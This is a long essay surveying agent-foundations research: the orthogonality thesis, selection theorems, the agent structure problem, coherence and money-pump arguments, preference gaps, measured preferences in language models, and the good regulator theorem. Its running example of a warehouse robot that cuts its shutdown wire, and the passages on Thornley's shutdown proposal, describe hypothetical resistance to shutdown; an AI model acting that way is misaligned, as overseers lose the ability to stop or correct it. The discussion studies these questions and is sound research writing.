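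Bostrom's thesis concerns intelligence in this narrow sense, not rationality in any richer sense. That is his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly without being able to understand them.

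The thesis is only about what can exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it modestly, as the claim that a developer who has made a system very good at means-ends reasoning has no guarantee that the system has any particular final goal. This leaves open which goals are common, and it doesn't make AI unpredictable. Bostrom names three ways to predict what a system will do. One can know which goal its designers gave it, if they were competent, know that it is a copy of a human mind, or work out which means would help with nearly any goal. The argument about power begins with the third.

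*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and calls stories about AI systems that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence and values aren't separate in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about organisms, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who could accept that evolution never produces a sand-counter and still hold that one is possible. The objection does count against anyone who infers that we are likely to build such a mind just because one is possible.

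### Minds that some process is likely to produce

Agents either evolve or have makers, and so far the makers have themselves evolved, so actual minds are not a random sample from Yudkowsky's map. One commenter on the Alignment Forum concludes that the orthogonality thesis is true but not very useful. The commenter thinks an unfamiliar AI is more likely to be a botched attempt at a helpful tool than a paperclip maximiser, so a theory of makers' typical mistakes would be more useful.

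Mateusz Bagiński compared agents with other complex systems in the debate about experiments. He and his colleagues have also worked on a more general account of why the agents we know occupy only some regions of the map, and they suggest three kinds of constraint.

The most basic requirement is that an agent persist as a thing. Otherwise nobody could say that what acts now is the same agent that acted yesterday. An agent would last longest if it could shut the world out completely, but it also has to let in food and information, so every agent is a compromise between these two needs.

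Natural selection operates wherever the members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. It adds a further constraint because it can only modify what already exists, so the agents it produces retain features of their ancestors. Bacteria and humans, for example, share most of the genetic code because they have a common ancestor. We can't infer from this what an engineered mind must contain.

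Constraints from reason apply to agents that can think about many kinds of problem. Such an agent encounters truths, such as those of arithmetic, that hold whatever the physical world is like. Bagiński and his colleagues give an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He listed a few requirements for any measure of how plausible a statement is, including consistency, and showed that only ordinary probability meets them. Most of the mathematics in agent foundations concerns constraints of this kind. They are the best candidates for something humans and AI systems share, because they don't depend on a common ancestor.

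In living things the three come in a fixed order. Selection can act only on things that are already stable, and reason can constrain only animals that selection has made clever. An engineer can ignore this order and build an AI system that may reason well without ever having had to keep itself alive, since a company pays for its electricity and replaces its broken chips. So it is risky to infer from animals that a capable AI will care about survival for its own sake.

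Bagiński and his colleagues hope for a theory of agents like one that biologists have for the size of bacteria. As a bacterium gets larger, ribosomes, which make its proteins, take up a growing share of its volume, and at about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres they would fill it entirely. A bacterium of about 10⁻²¹ cubic metres would be all DNA. Most bacteria fall between these limits, and the exceptions have unusual designs. The giants of the genus *Thiomargarita* devote about 98 per cent of their volume to storage compartments that need few new proteins. A similar theory of agents would predict which designs are likely and the trade-offs that exceptions require. It would not cover every possible mind, and Bagiński and his colleagues admit that their whole approach may be misguided.

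### Minds that pass a test

One can also ask what any mind that performs well must be like, wherever it came from. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market in which bad traders go bankrupt. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds the case of a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others. The theorist can ignore most of the differences between these processes because they all eliminate whatever performs badly.

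Wentworth wants selection theorems to reveal an agent's "type signature", a term he borrows from programming. It covers what parts the agent has, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical stuff the agent is made of. For instance, it would specify whether the agent's goals are about states of the world, whole histories, or something in the agent's own model. He also suggests looking for theorems that explain facts from biology, such as that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains. Existing selection theorems mostly concern consistent preferences or, as in *General agents contain world models* (2025), what an agent must know about its environment.

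An aspiring selection theorist who reviewed the programme compared it with the result about sorting, which applies to every program that sorts by comparison, including those nobody has written yet. The reviewer expects selection theorems, likewise, to still hold when people change how they build AI, but had doubts about the theorems on preferences, which describe a type of agent that real agents may not resemble.

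What such a theorem shows depends on the test. Altair gives the example of a test made up entirely of mazes without loops. A system can get out of every one by always keeping to the left-hand wall, without a map or a plan. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several results in which different sets of tasks require an agent to have different structures, and remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish two situations if no task requires it to. If the warehouse robot works only in daylight, its scores can't show whether it knows what a light switch does.

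Some tests are also so easy that a system can pass them without a mind. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 19 degrees in ordinary weather. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on one of Wentworth's posts, proposes a harder version, in which the thermostat must hold the temperature while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool the room. An ordinary thermostat would fail as soon as someone cut the power. A device that succeeded would have to foresee attacks it had never encountered, and it is hard to see how it could do that without something that could fairly be called a world model.

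### From behaviour to structure

That intuition is an instance of what researchers call the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a conjecture, not yet stated exactly, that a system that behaves like an agent probably has an agent's structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019. The conjecture matters for safety because tests only show what a system does in the situations tested. If testers knew that the system contained a planner and a goal, they could say more about what it would do in other situations.

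In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) says a solution would prove that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. He defines a search process as a part that takes in a problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan, and that interacts with the rest of the system only in this way. He would not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts. The researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a solution.

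In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) sets up the problem as a filter. The filter runs every policy from a large collection in every environment from another large collection for a certain time, scores the results, and removes the low-scoring policies. The next step is to examine the internal structure of the policies that remain.

Some of these systems may be lookup tables, like a robot that looks up each move instead of planning it. A table with a row for every sequence of observations a system could have received can copy any behaviour over a limited time, including a person's, without containing a model, search or goal. So no finite set of behavioural tests can prove that a system isn't a table.

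One can do better by looking at the system's size. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to whatever has been said. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates its size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build such a table, even though people hold conversations of that length every day.

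*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives a bound for more modest cases. Suppose a black box has answered n different questions correctly, each with a different answer, and no answer doubles as a question. A table of these results has 2n entries, and a compressed table gives each entry a code word. If the code is to be readable without gaps between the words, there can't be too many short ones. More exactly, the lengths ℓ of the code words, in bits, must satisfy

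Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, summed over all the code words.

When every entry appears once, the cheapest choice is to make all the code words log₂(2n) bits long, which brings the sum to exactly 1. The table then takes up at least

2n × log₂(2n) bits,

and the program that searches and decodes it takes up more. Suppose the program in the box is 1,000 bytes long, which is 8,000 bits. For n = 413 the bound is about 8,004 bits, so 413 right answers show that the box contains something other than a plain table. If the answers had been an even mix of yes and no, the table could have used very short code words for them, and the bound for the same 413 questions would have been only about 4,800 bits. For a language model whose weights take up ten trillion bits, about 130 billion distinct right answers would be enough.

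The bound excludes very little. The box may compute some other function that happens to agree with the expected one on the questions asked, or it may combine a calculation with a small table. One commenter said that nearly all real programs are such mixtures, and that which algorithm a system uses matters much more than whether it uses a table. Choi's example of an adding circuit is neither a lookup table nor an agent, so ruling out a table doesn't show that a system is an agent. A circuit that adds longer numbers needs more parts, but it is tiny compared with a table of all the sums.

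Altair hopes that a stricter filter will leave only agents. The number of rows a table needs grows exponentially with how long the policy runs, while a program that plans can stay the same length. A cap on length should therefore remove the tables. A cap that is too low would also remove the agents, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a real agent. He wants a formula that takes a system's size, running time and score and returns the least amount of agent structure it must have. In 2024 his team had not yet defined "amount of agent structure", so they had no conjecture to try to prove. The setup also keeps the agent separate from its environment, as in Alexei's video game, and leaves embedded agents like Emmy for later.

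Readers of Wentworth's post proposed several counterexamples, including a virus that plans nothing but makes people all over the world cough. Adam Jermyn replied that a virus that never changes doesn't steer the world robustly, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. If the virus evolves, it may keep spreading, but then evolution is doing the steering, and Jermyn found it hard to say whether evolution has a world model.

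Alex Flint, who had proposed the virus, also described a planner with no separate model in it. It starts with an arbitrary plan and samples many possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence and adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work in each, giving more weight to models with higher scores. It then repeats the process with fresh samples. After enough rounds it should reach the same plan as an agent that settles its beliefs before acting on them, but its memory never holds an overall picture of the world. Flint expects this method to take more computation and wants to know whether the most efficient planners have to keep modelling and planning separate. If they do, a limit on computing time might force agents into the structure Wentworth describes even where a limit on length would not.

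Wentworth told Flint that a convincing counterexample might make him decide that the problem needed another condition. He also lets a proof use any one realistic description of the world, but requires a disproof to rule out all of them. This is reasonable while people are still looking for the right statement, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. Nobody should use the conjecture as a premise until someone states it exactly.

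Garrabrant's broader version also allows the agent-like structure to be in the system's history, or in the process that drew someone's attention to the system. If a table played brilliant chess, somebody or something must have worked out the moves. That seems right, but it changes how we can use the claim. We could infer that there was a planner somewhere, but we couldn't find it by inspecting only the table.

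### Six cases

The six systems below all exist, so they are all possible. They differ in origin, in how widely they can act, and in internal structure.

| System | What produced it | Can it reach many goals in many settings? | Does it have a model, a search process and a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Engineers | No | It has a target temperature and no search |
| Chess engine | Programmers, often with training | No, it plays one game | Yes, if it searches through future moves |
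| Ant colony | Natural selection | In many places, but with few goals | No single part appears to hold a plan |
| Company | Founders, laws and markets | Yes | Yes, spread over people and documents |
| Human | Natural selection | Yes | Yes, but closely mixed together |
| Language-model agent (2026) | Training, plus ordinary software | Yes, at least within software | The goal is often a written instruction; the rest is hard to locate |

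Chess engines are the clearest example of how performance and structure can vary independently. Many have a well-defined agent structure, with a description of the board, a search through possible moves and a score for each position. But they aren't generally capable, because they can only play chess. Other programs use a trained network that proposes a good move without any explicit search. Someone who saw only the games might not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

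The colony and the company raise the question of where an agent ends. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a researcher discusses with the language model Claude when a group counts as an agent, and suggests asking whether it helps to model the group as one. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we take the "intentional stance" when we predict a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. A company passes this test easily, because one can often predict what it will do from what it wants to sell, without knowing any of its employees. But a theorem about a single agent with one set of preferences may fit each employee better than the company, or the other way round.

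A language-model agent is a network that produces text, plus a program that carries out the commands in that text and feeds the results back. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such agents with brains, where the machinery for prediction is mixed with the machinery for movement, memory and the senses. METR's results on long tasks put these agents alongside humans and companies on performance, at least for software. Their place in the last column is much less certain. A selection theorem could cover them based on their performance, but they can't serve as an example for an argument that starts from "a system with a goal and a planner inside" until someone has checked that they contain both.

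### Whether "agent" names anything in nature

Some critics think the whole search rests on a mistake, because agency isn't a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that exists independently of human interests, such as gold. Weeds aren't a natural kind, because gardeners decide which plants count as weeds. If agency is more like that, then the usefulness of describing people as agents doesn't show that they share a common essence. The critics worry most that treating agency as a natural kind leads people to assume tacitly that an ideal, such as the perfect maximiser of expected utility, is what agents really are. People then treat humans as poor copies of that ideal and expect AI systems to become more like it.

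Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, supports the critics with the example of a slime mould, a single cell without a brain that can find the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist sees feedback loops with a minimal sort of goal, while a developmental biologist sees a clear case of goal-directed behaviour. A cognitive scientist will probably deny that the mould is an agent because it has no mental picture of the maze. A computer scientist sees a search procedure carried out by a cell. Each description is useful for different predictions. Hallgren concludes that calling something an agent means choosing a way to model it, and that the choice depends on what one wants to predict.

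This criticism doesn't undermine the theorems. A proof about everything that meets a condition holds whether or not the condition marks a natural kind, just as the result about sorting holds even though "sorting by comparison" is a human category. One reader also replied to the critics that agency is as useful in science as many concepts in biology, and that usefulness may be all that a natural kind needs. The criticism is stronger against forecasts. If someone predicts that AI systems will become more and more like ideal agents because that is where agency leads, they have to name a process that would cause the change.

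Eric Drexler, who studies how people might organise advanced AI, similarly complains that the field of AI safety has assumed, almost as dogma, that every sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals have one point of view and one sequence of actions, and their ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry. Drexler adds that even the rational agent of economics was invented as an idealised model of people.

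Drexler is right that the mathematics inherits something from this picture, since the usual setup has one agent, one stream of observations and one stream of actions. Such a system needs goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, but people already divide these up. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor plans and acts. A company's board makes plans for the benefit of its shareholders, and other people carry them out. Google Maps can plan a route but can't steer the car. AI could make it easy to get each of the four from a different place.

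The planning part doesn't need to have goals of its own, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wishing to steal anything. In practice, though, it may be hard to train a powerful planner without it acquiring some goal of its own. Dividing a system into parts also makes the theorems harder to use. If a combination of four systems passes a test, a selection theorem might show that the combination contains a world model, but not which of the four has it. Checking each system separately could also miss what they do together.

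In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a highly capable system that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. It would help scientists and check the actions that AI agents propose, but have no goals in the world. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and how much it can do. Their example of lacking the last is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but can't act on the world.

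If such a system is possible, "capable" can't simply mean "intelligent" in claims about any capable mind. A Scientist AI might understand physics better than any human and still fall outside every theorem about agents that reach their goals. But Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could easily turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, telling it what happened and asking again. The theorems might then apply to the whole loop, including whoever or whatever carries out the answers. They also say that competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems. Even if people build capable systems that aren't agents, many may be turned into agents without rules or safeguards to prevent it.

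## Whether capable minds must have consistent preferences

Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, because an agent that doesn't can be exploited. The argument has two premises. The first is that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off than another available strategy would in some way it cares about, and better off in none. The second is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. If both are true, the warehouse robot that cut the wire because 9 is more than 7 is a reasonable model of any advanced AI, whatever its hardware or training.

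Thornley (2023) disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. Researchers usually support this premise by citing "coherence theorems", but Thornley points out that several of the cited theorems have nothing to do with exploitation. Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem rules out dominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

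### The expected utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X. The theorem assumes four axioms.

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
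- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every probability p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

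An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose the robot's best outcome is a full shift of work, with utility 1, its worst is no work, with utility 0, and half a shift lies in between. The axioms guarantee that for some probability p, the robot is indifferent between half a shift for certain and a lottery that gives a full shift with probability p and otherwise no work. If p is 0.6, half a shift has utility 0.6. By independence, the robot can substitute that lottery for half a shift in any other lottery, so a coin toss between half a shift and no work is as good as a 30 per cent chance of a full shift. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the robot prefers the lottery with the highest chance.

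The theorem therefore describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to think a capable agent will satisfy them. People use money pumps to argue that capable agents will.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but has lost 3 dollars, and it has the same reason to repeat the trades. No utility function fits its preferences, because the utility of A would have to be higher than itself.

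An agent with a good memory might stop after one round, having lost little, but to stop it has to turn down a swap it prefers. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the four axioms with arguments of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*. He considers the pumps for the first three compelling and is less confident about the one for continuity. The pumps are supposed to work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

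Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires the axioms. AI safety researchers need to predict that advanced AI systems will in fact satisfy them, which doesn't follow, because a system could be irrational in ways that never leave it worse off. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an advanced AI can have incomplete preferences without being worse off for it, those arguments no longer apply either.

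### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires more than that an agent choose something when it has to. It also rules out gaps in the agent's preferences, which are different from indifference. Most people are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each, so adding a dollar to either pot settles the choice. Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Someone who can't rank these probably still can't when the egg comes with a dollar bill (A+), although they would certainly take A+ over A.

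No utility function can represent an agent that prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and B would have the same utility, and so would A+ and B. Then A+ and A would have the same utility too, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+.

Suppose the agent starts with A+. Someone offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up with A when it could have kept A+. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this agent never has to make the losing trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps B. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never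 preferred A to B.

Thornley proves that the policy protects the agent from every money pump meant to show that preferences must be complete, and never requires the agent to act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work out in advance what it would do later.

The second assumption matters most when the offers come in the other order. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If it sees only the first offer, it may decline and miss A+. Thornley would blame this on ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences can also miss a good trade it doesn't know about. That seems right, but real agents are always somewhat ignorant, and a designer who knew that B can often be swapped for A+ might well give the agent a fixed habit of accepting B.

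Another reply is that the policy completes the agent's preferences a little at a time. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, it will refuse A from then on, just as if it preferred B to A. But a copy of the agent that met different offers would complete its preferences differently. One could fit a utility function to each copy's later choices, but the argument was meant to predict such choices, and nobody could have predicted them from a utility function that the copies had at the start.

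People seem to have many such gaps. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, suggests that they can arise when someone considers several rankings of their options reasonable and cannot reach an overall judgement where the rankings conflict. An AI that learns from millions of people who disagree could end up in the same position.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that applies even if an agent satisfies all four axioms. Take any agent and list what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. Then define

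U(h, a) = 1 if the agent takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises this utility function. The same is true of a thermostat, or of the creature in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that only twitches. So if all we know about a system is that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about its behaviour.

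The money pump argument has the same weakness. An agent that pays 3 dollars to return to A may have wanted to hold A, then C, then B, and then A again. AI Impacts compares this agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. If an agent can care about whole histories, no pump is guaranteed to harm it. The pump works if the agent cares only about what it holds at the end, but anyone making the argument has to show that the agent cares about nothing else.

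*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. The best candidate for this connection is training. If developers grade a software agent on whether its program works at the end, an agent that keeps undoing its own changes wastes time and scores badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. Natural selection similarly works against animals that wander in circles while hungry.

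This is a good reason to expect some consistency, but it depends on how people train AI systems and might not hold if they trained them differently. It also applies only to what the grades measure. A warehouse robot graded on speed will learn not to carry a box from one bay to another and back. But if it has circular preferences about the colours of boxes, and colour never affects its score, training does not select against them.

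### Markets and committees

An agent can also lack a utility function because it is made of several agents, each with its own. Wentworth once used financial markets as his main example. Markets are very hard to exploit, but he argued that a market of traders who each maximise utility doesn't maximise any utility function of its own.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reduces this to two traders and two goods. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is

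log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m),

so doubling her peppers is worth twice as much to her as doubling her mushrooms. Suppose that Bob's tastes are the reverse, that they own 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms between them, and that they trade until neither can gain without a loss to the other. If Alice has 80 per cent of the wealth, a pepper will trade for 1.5 mushrooms. If Bob has 80 per cent, it will trade for about 0.67. An outsider who offers 1.2 mushrooms for a pepper will therefore get a refusal in Alice's market and a deal in Bob's, although the two markets contain exactly the same goods. No utility function of the total goods gives both answers. But nobody can pump either market, because each trader refuses any swap that leaves them worse off.

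Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that such a market still misses possible gains. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice or Bob gets the 80 per cent. If Alice wins, an outsider will offer 1.2 mushrooms for a pepper. If Bob wins, an outsider will offer a pepper for 0.8 mushrooms. The market will refuse whichever offer comes, but accepting it would on average leave the market with as many peppers and 0.2 more mushrooms. Alice and Bob can get this gain by agreeing before the toss to split the wealth equally whoever wins. A pepper is then worth one mushroom either way, so the market accepts whichever offer comes and behaves like a single agent with consistent preferences.

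In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and a co-author extend this to any system with preference gaps that no utility function can represent. Their example is two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the other vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can agree to give up these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they eat anchovy as often as before. The only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both prefer. Wentworth concludes that systems with such gaps will tend to make agreements, or alter themselves, until the gaps are gone.

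Wentworth returned to the question because Thornley had proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to solve the shutdown problem. Suppose the warehouse robot has no preference between finishing its shift and stopping early, and adding a point to either outcome or taking one away doesn't change that. Cutting the wire would lower its score on the shifts it finishes and wouldn't get it anything it prefers, so it has no reason to cut it. If capable agents tend to close their gaps, this safeguard may not last.

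Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead can reach pepperoni without completing its preferences, because it accepts anchovy knowing that pepperoni will follow. Wentworth's argument is strongest when a designer or training process that looks ahead is shaping an agent that doesn't. That could well describe how companies train AI systems, so developers who want an AI to keep gaps in its preferences may have to protect them during training. The pizza agreement also requires both friends to expect roughly the same offers. The traders have to sign theirs before they know who will be rich, and many people in real markets never had the chance to do that.

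### Preferences measured in language models

Language models are a good place to look for consistency that training didn't directly reward, since developers have little reason to train a model to rank a kayak against a fall in world poverty. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including those two, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

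P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit and the consistency of preferences both improved as models became larger. Random answers would put a quarter of all sets of three outcomes into a cycle, but the largest models' answers did so for less than 1 per cent. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. In tests on GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings hardly changed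 when the researchers translated or reworded the questions.

This was impressive evidence against the view that language models have no preferences at all. But pooling the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counted such habits as incoherence and made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones still had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycles and a general index of ability. Leaving out the six models with the strongest habits weakened this only slightly, to −0.60. When the models chose between professional tasks, the correlation among the less biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

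Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether a preference cycle comes from the position of the options or from conflicting values. They are right about exploitation, since whoever makes the offers can usually choose the order of the options. But the source of the cycle matters to anyone who wants to know what a model values, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a value.

A harder test resembles the choice between A, A+ and B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed. Results ranged from 10.1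 per cent for a model that had only its initial training on text to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models could usually identify the better version when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, choosing it about 97 per cent of the time.

Larger models didn't reliably pass more often. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Time to reason raised these rates to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, respectively.

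The test is strict, because a drop from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that never chooses any of the seven versions passes. Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this, since its choices changed little from one version to the next. Failures were most common on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most, so some could come from gaps in a model's preferences rather than contradictions. A model that can't rank two things may answer arbitrarily, and slightly improving one of them may not change its answer. Forced choices make it hard to distinguish a gap from a contradiction, because the model isn't allowed to decline.

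The results also depend on how researchers ask. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found models fairly coherent about the economic content of a choice but sensitive to irrelevant features of the menu of options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models judged flights, apartments and hotels on a user's behalf, and their judgements often conflicted when the type of question changed. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o traded present against future money along a smooth curve, much as people do, but they excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives examples of badly inconsistent answers from small Qwen3 models, including one that explained why it preferred 14 dollars today and then chose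 the later payment.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. They then gave seven models writing tasks and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

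The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. The models also took account of what the sponsor would fund, because their work got worse when the cause was plainly harmful. Perhaps they put the same effort into any acceptable task, as a conscientious translator would. If so, the ranking isn't working as a goal, at least in these tasks. Similarly, a robot could consistently rank finishing its shift above stopping early whenever someone asked, and still leave the wire alone.

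## Whether capable minds must contain a model of the world

An agent with consistent preferences still has to know which of its actions lead to the outcomes it prefers. Several theorems assume that an agent performs well and conclude that it must have this knowledge. Performance is a promising starting point because researchers can measure it more easily than preferences. But the definition of "model" varies widely between the theorems, and the most famous one uses a very weak definition.

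### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They inferred that a living brain, insofar as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by modeling its surroundings.

In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S could be the weather, R the heating, and Z the temperature indoors. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

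H(Z) = −Σ P(z) × log₂ P(z), summed over all outcomes z.

It must also be as simple as possible. In the proof, this means that it doesn't randomise without need.

Suppose that on cold days a regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different temperatures. Always choosing the response whose temperature was already more common would make the temperature more predictable, so the coin-tossing regulator wasn't the best. If both responses lead to the same temperature, a simpler regulator could always pick one of them with the same result. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator gets the usual outcome in two of them and tosses a coin between that outcome and another in the third, so the usual outcome has a probability of 5/6 and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always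 chose the usual outcome in the third state too, the entropy would be zero.

The theorem therefore proves that the best and simplest regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, but not that it responds differently to different states. Suppose the warehouse stays at 19 degrees in any weather as long as the vents are shut. A device that always keeps them shut is a perfect regulator, and Conant and Ashby would have to call it a model of the weather, although it does the same thing in a storm and a heatwave. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would also count as a good regulator, because the theorem only requires the outcome to be predictable.

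Conant and Ashby conceded that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model if it is more complex than it needs to be. They also admitted that "model" has so many definitions that choosing a suitable one could seemingly make any claim true, including the one in their title, but they believed their own definition was natural enough to avoid this problem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, disagrees, because the definition also covers systems that don't use an internal model. Thobani concludes that the theorem isn't even evidence that agents need one, and the device that keeps the vents shut suggests that this is right.

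*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a repaired version, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer could choose another interpretation, perhaps with a simpler model, and the model doesn't have to match the true environment. The result is therefore about how people may describe a regulator, while for safety, researchers would want to show that a capable agent has learned something true.

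### What an agent with many goals must know

Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result of that kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of what every action does in every state.

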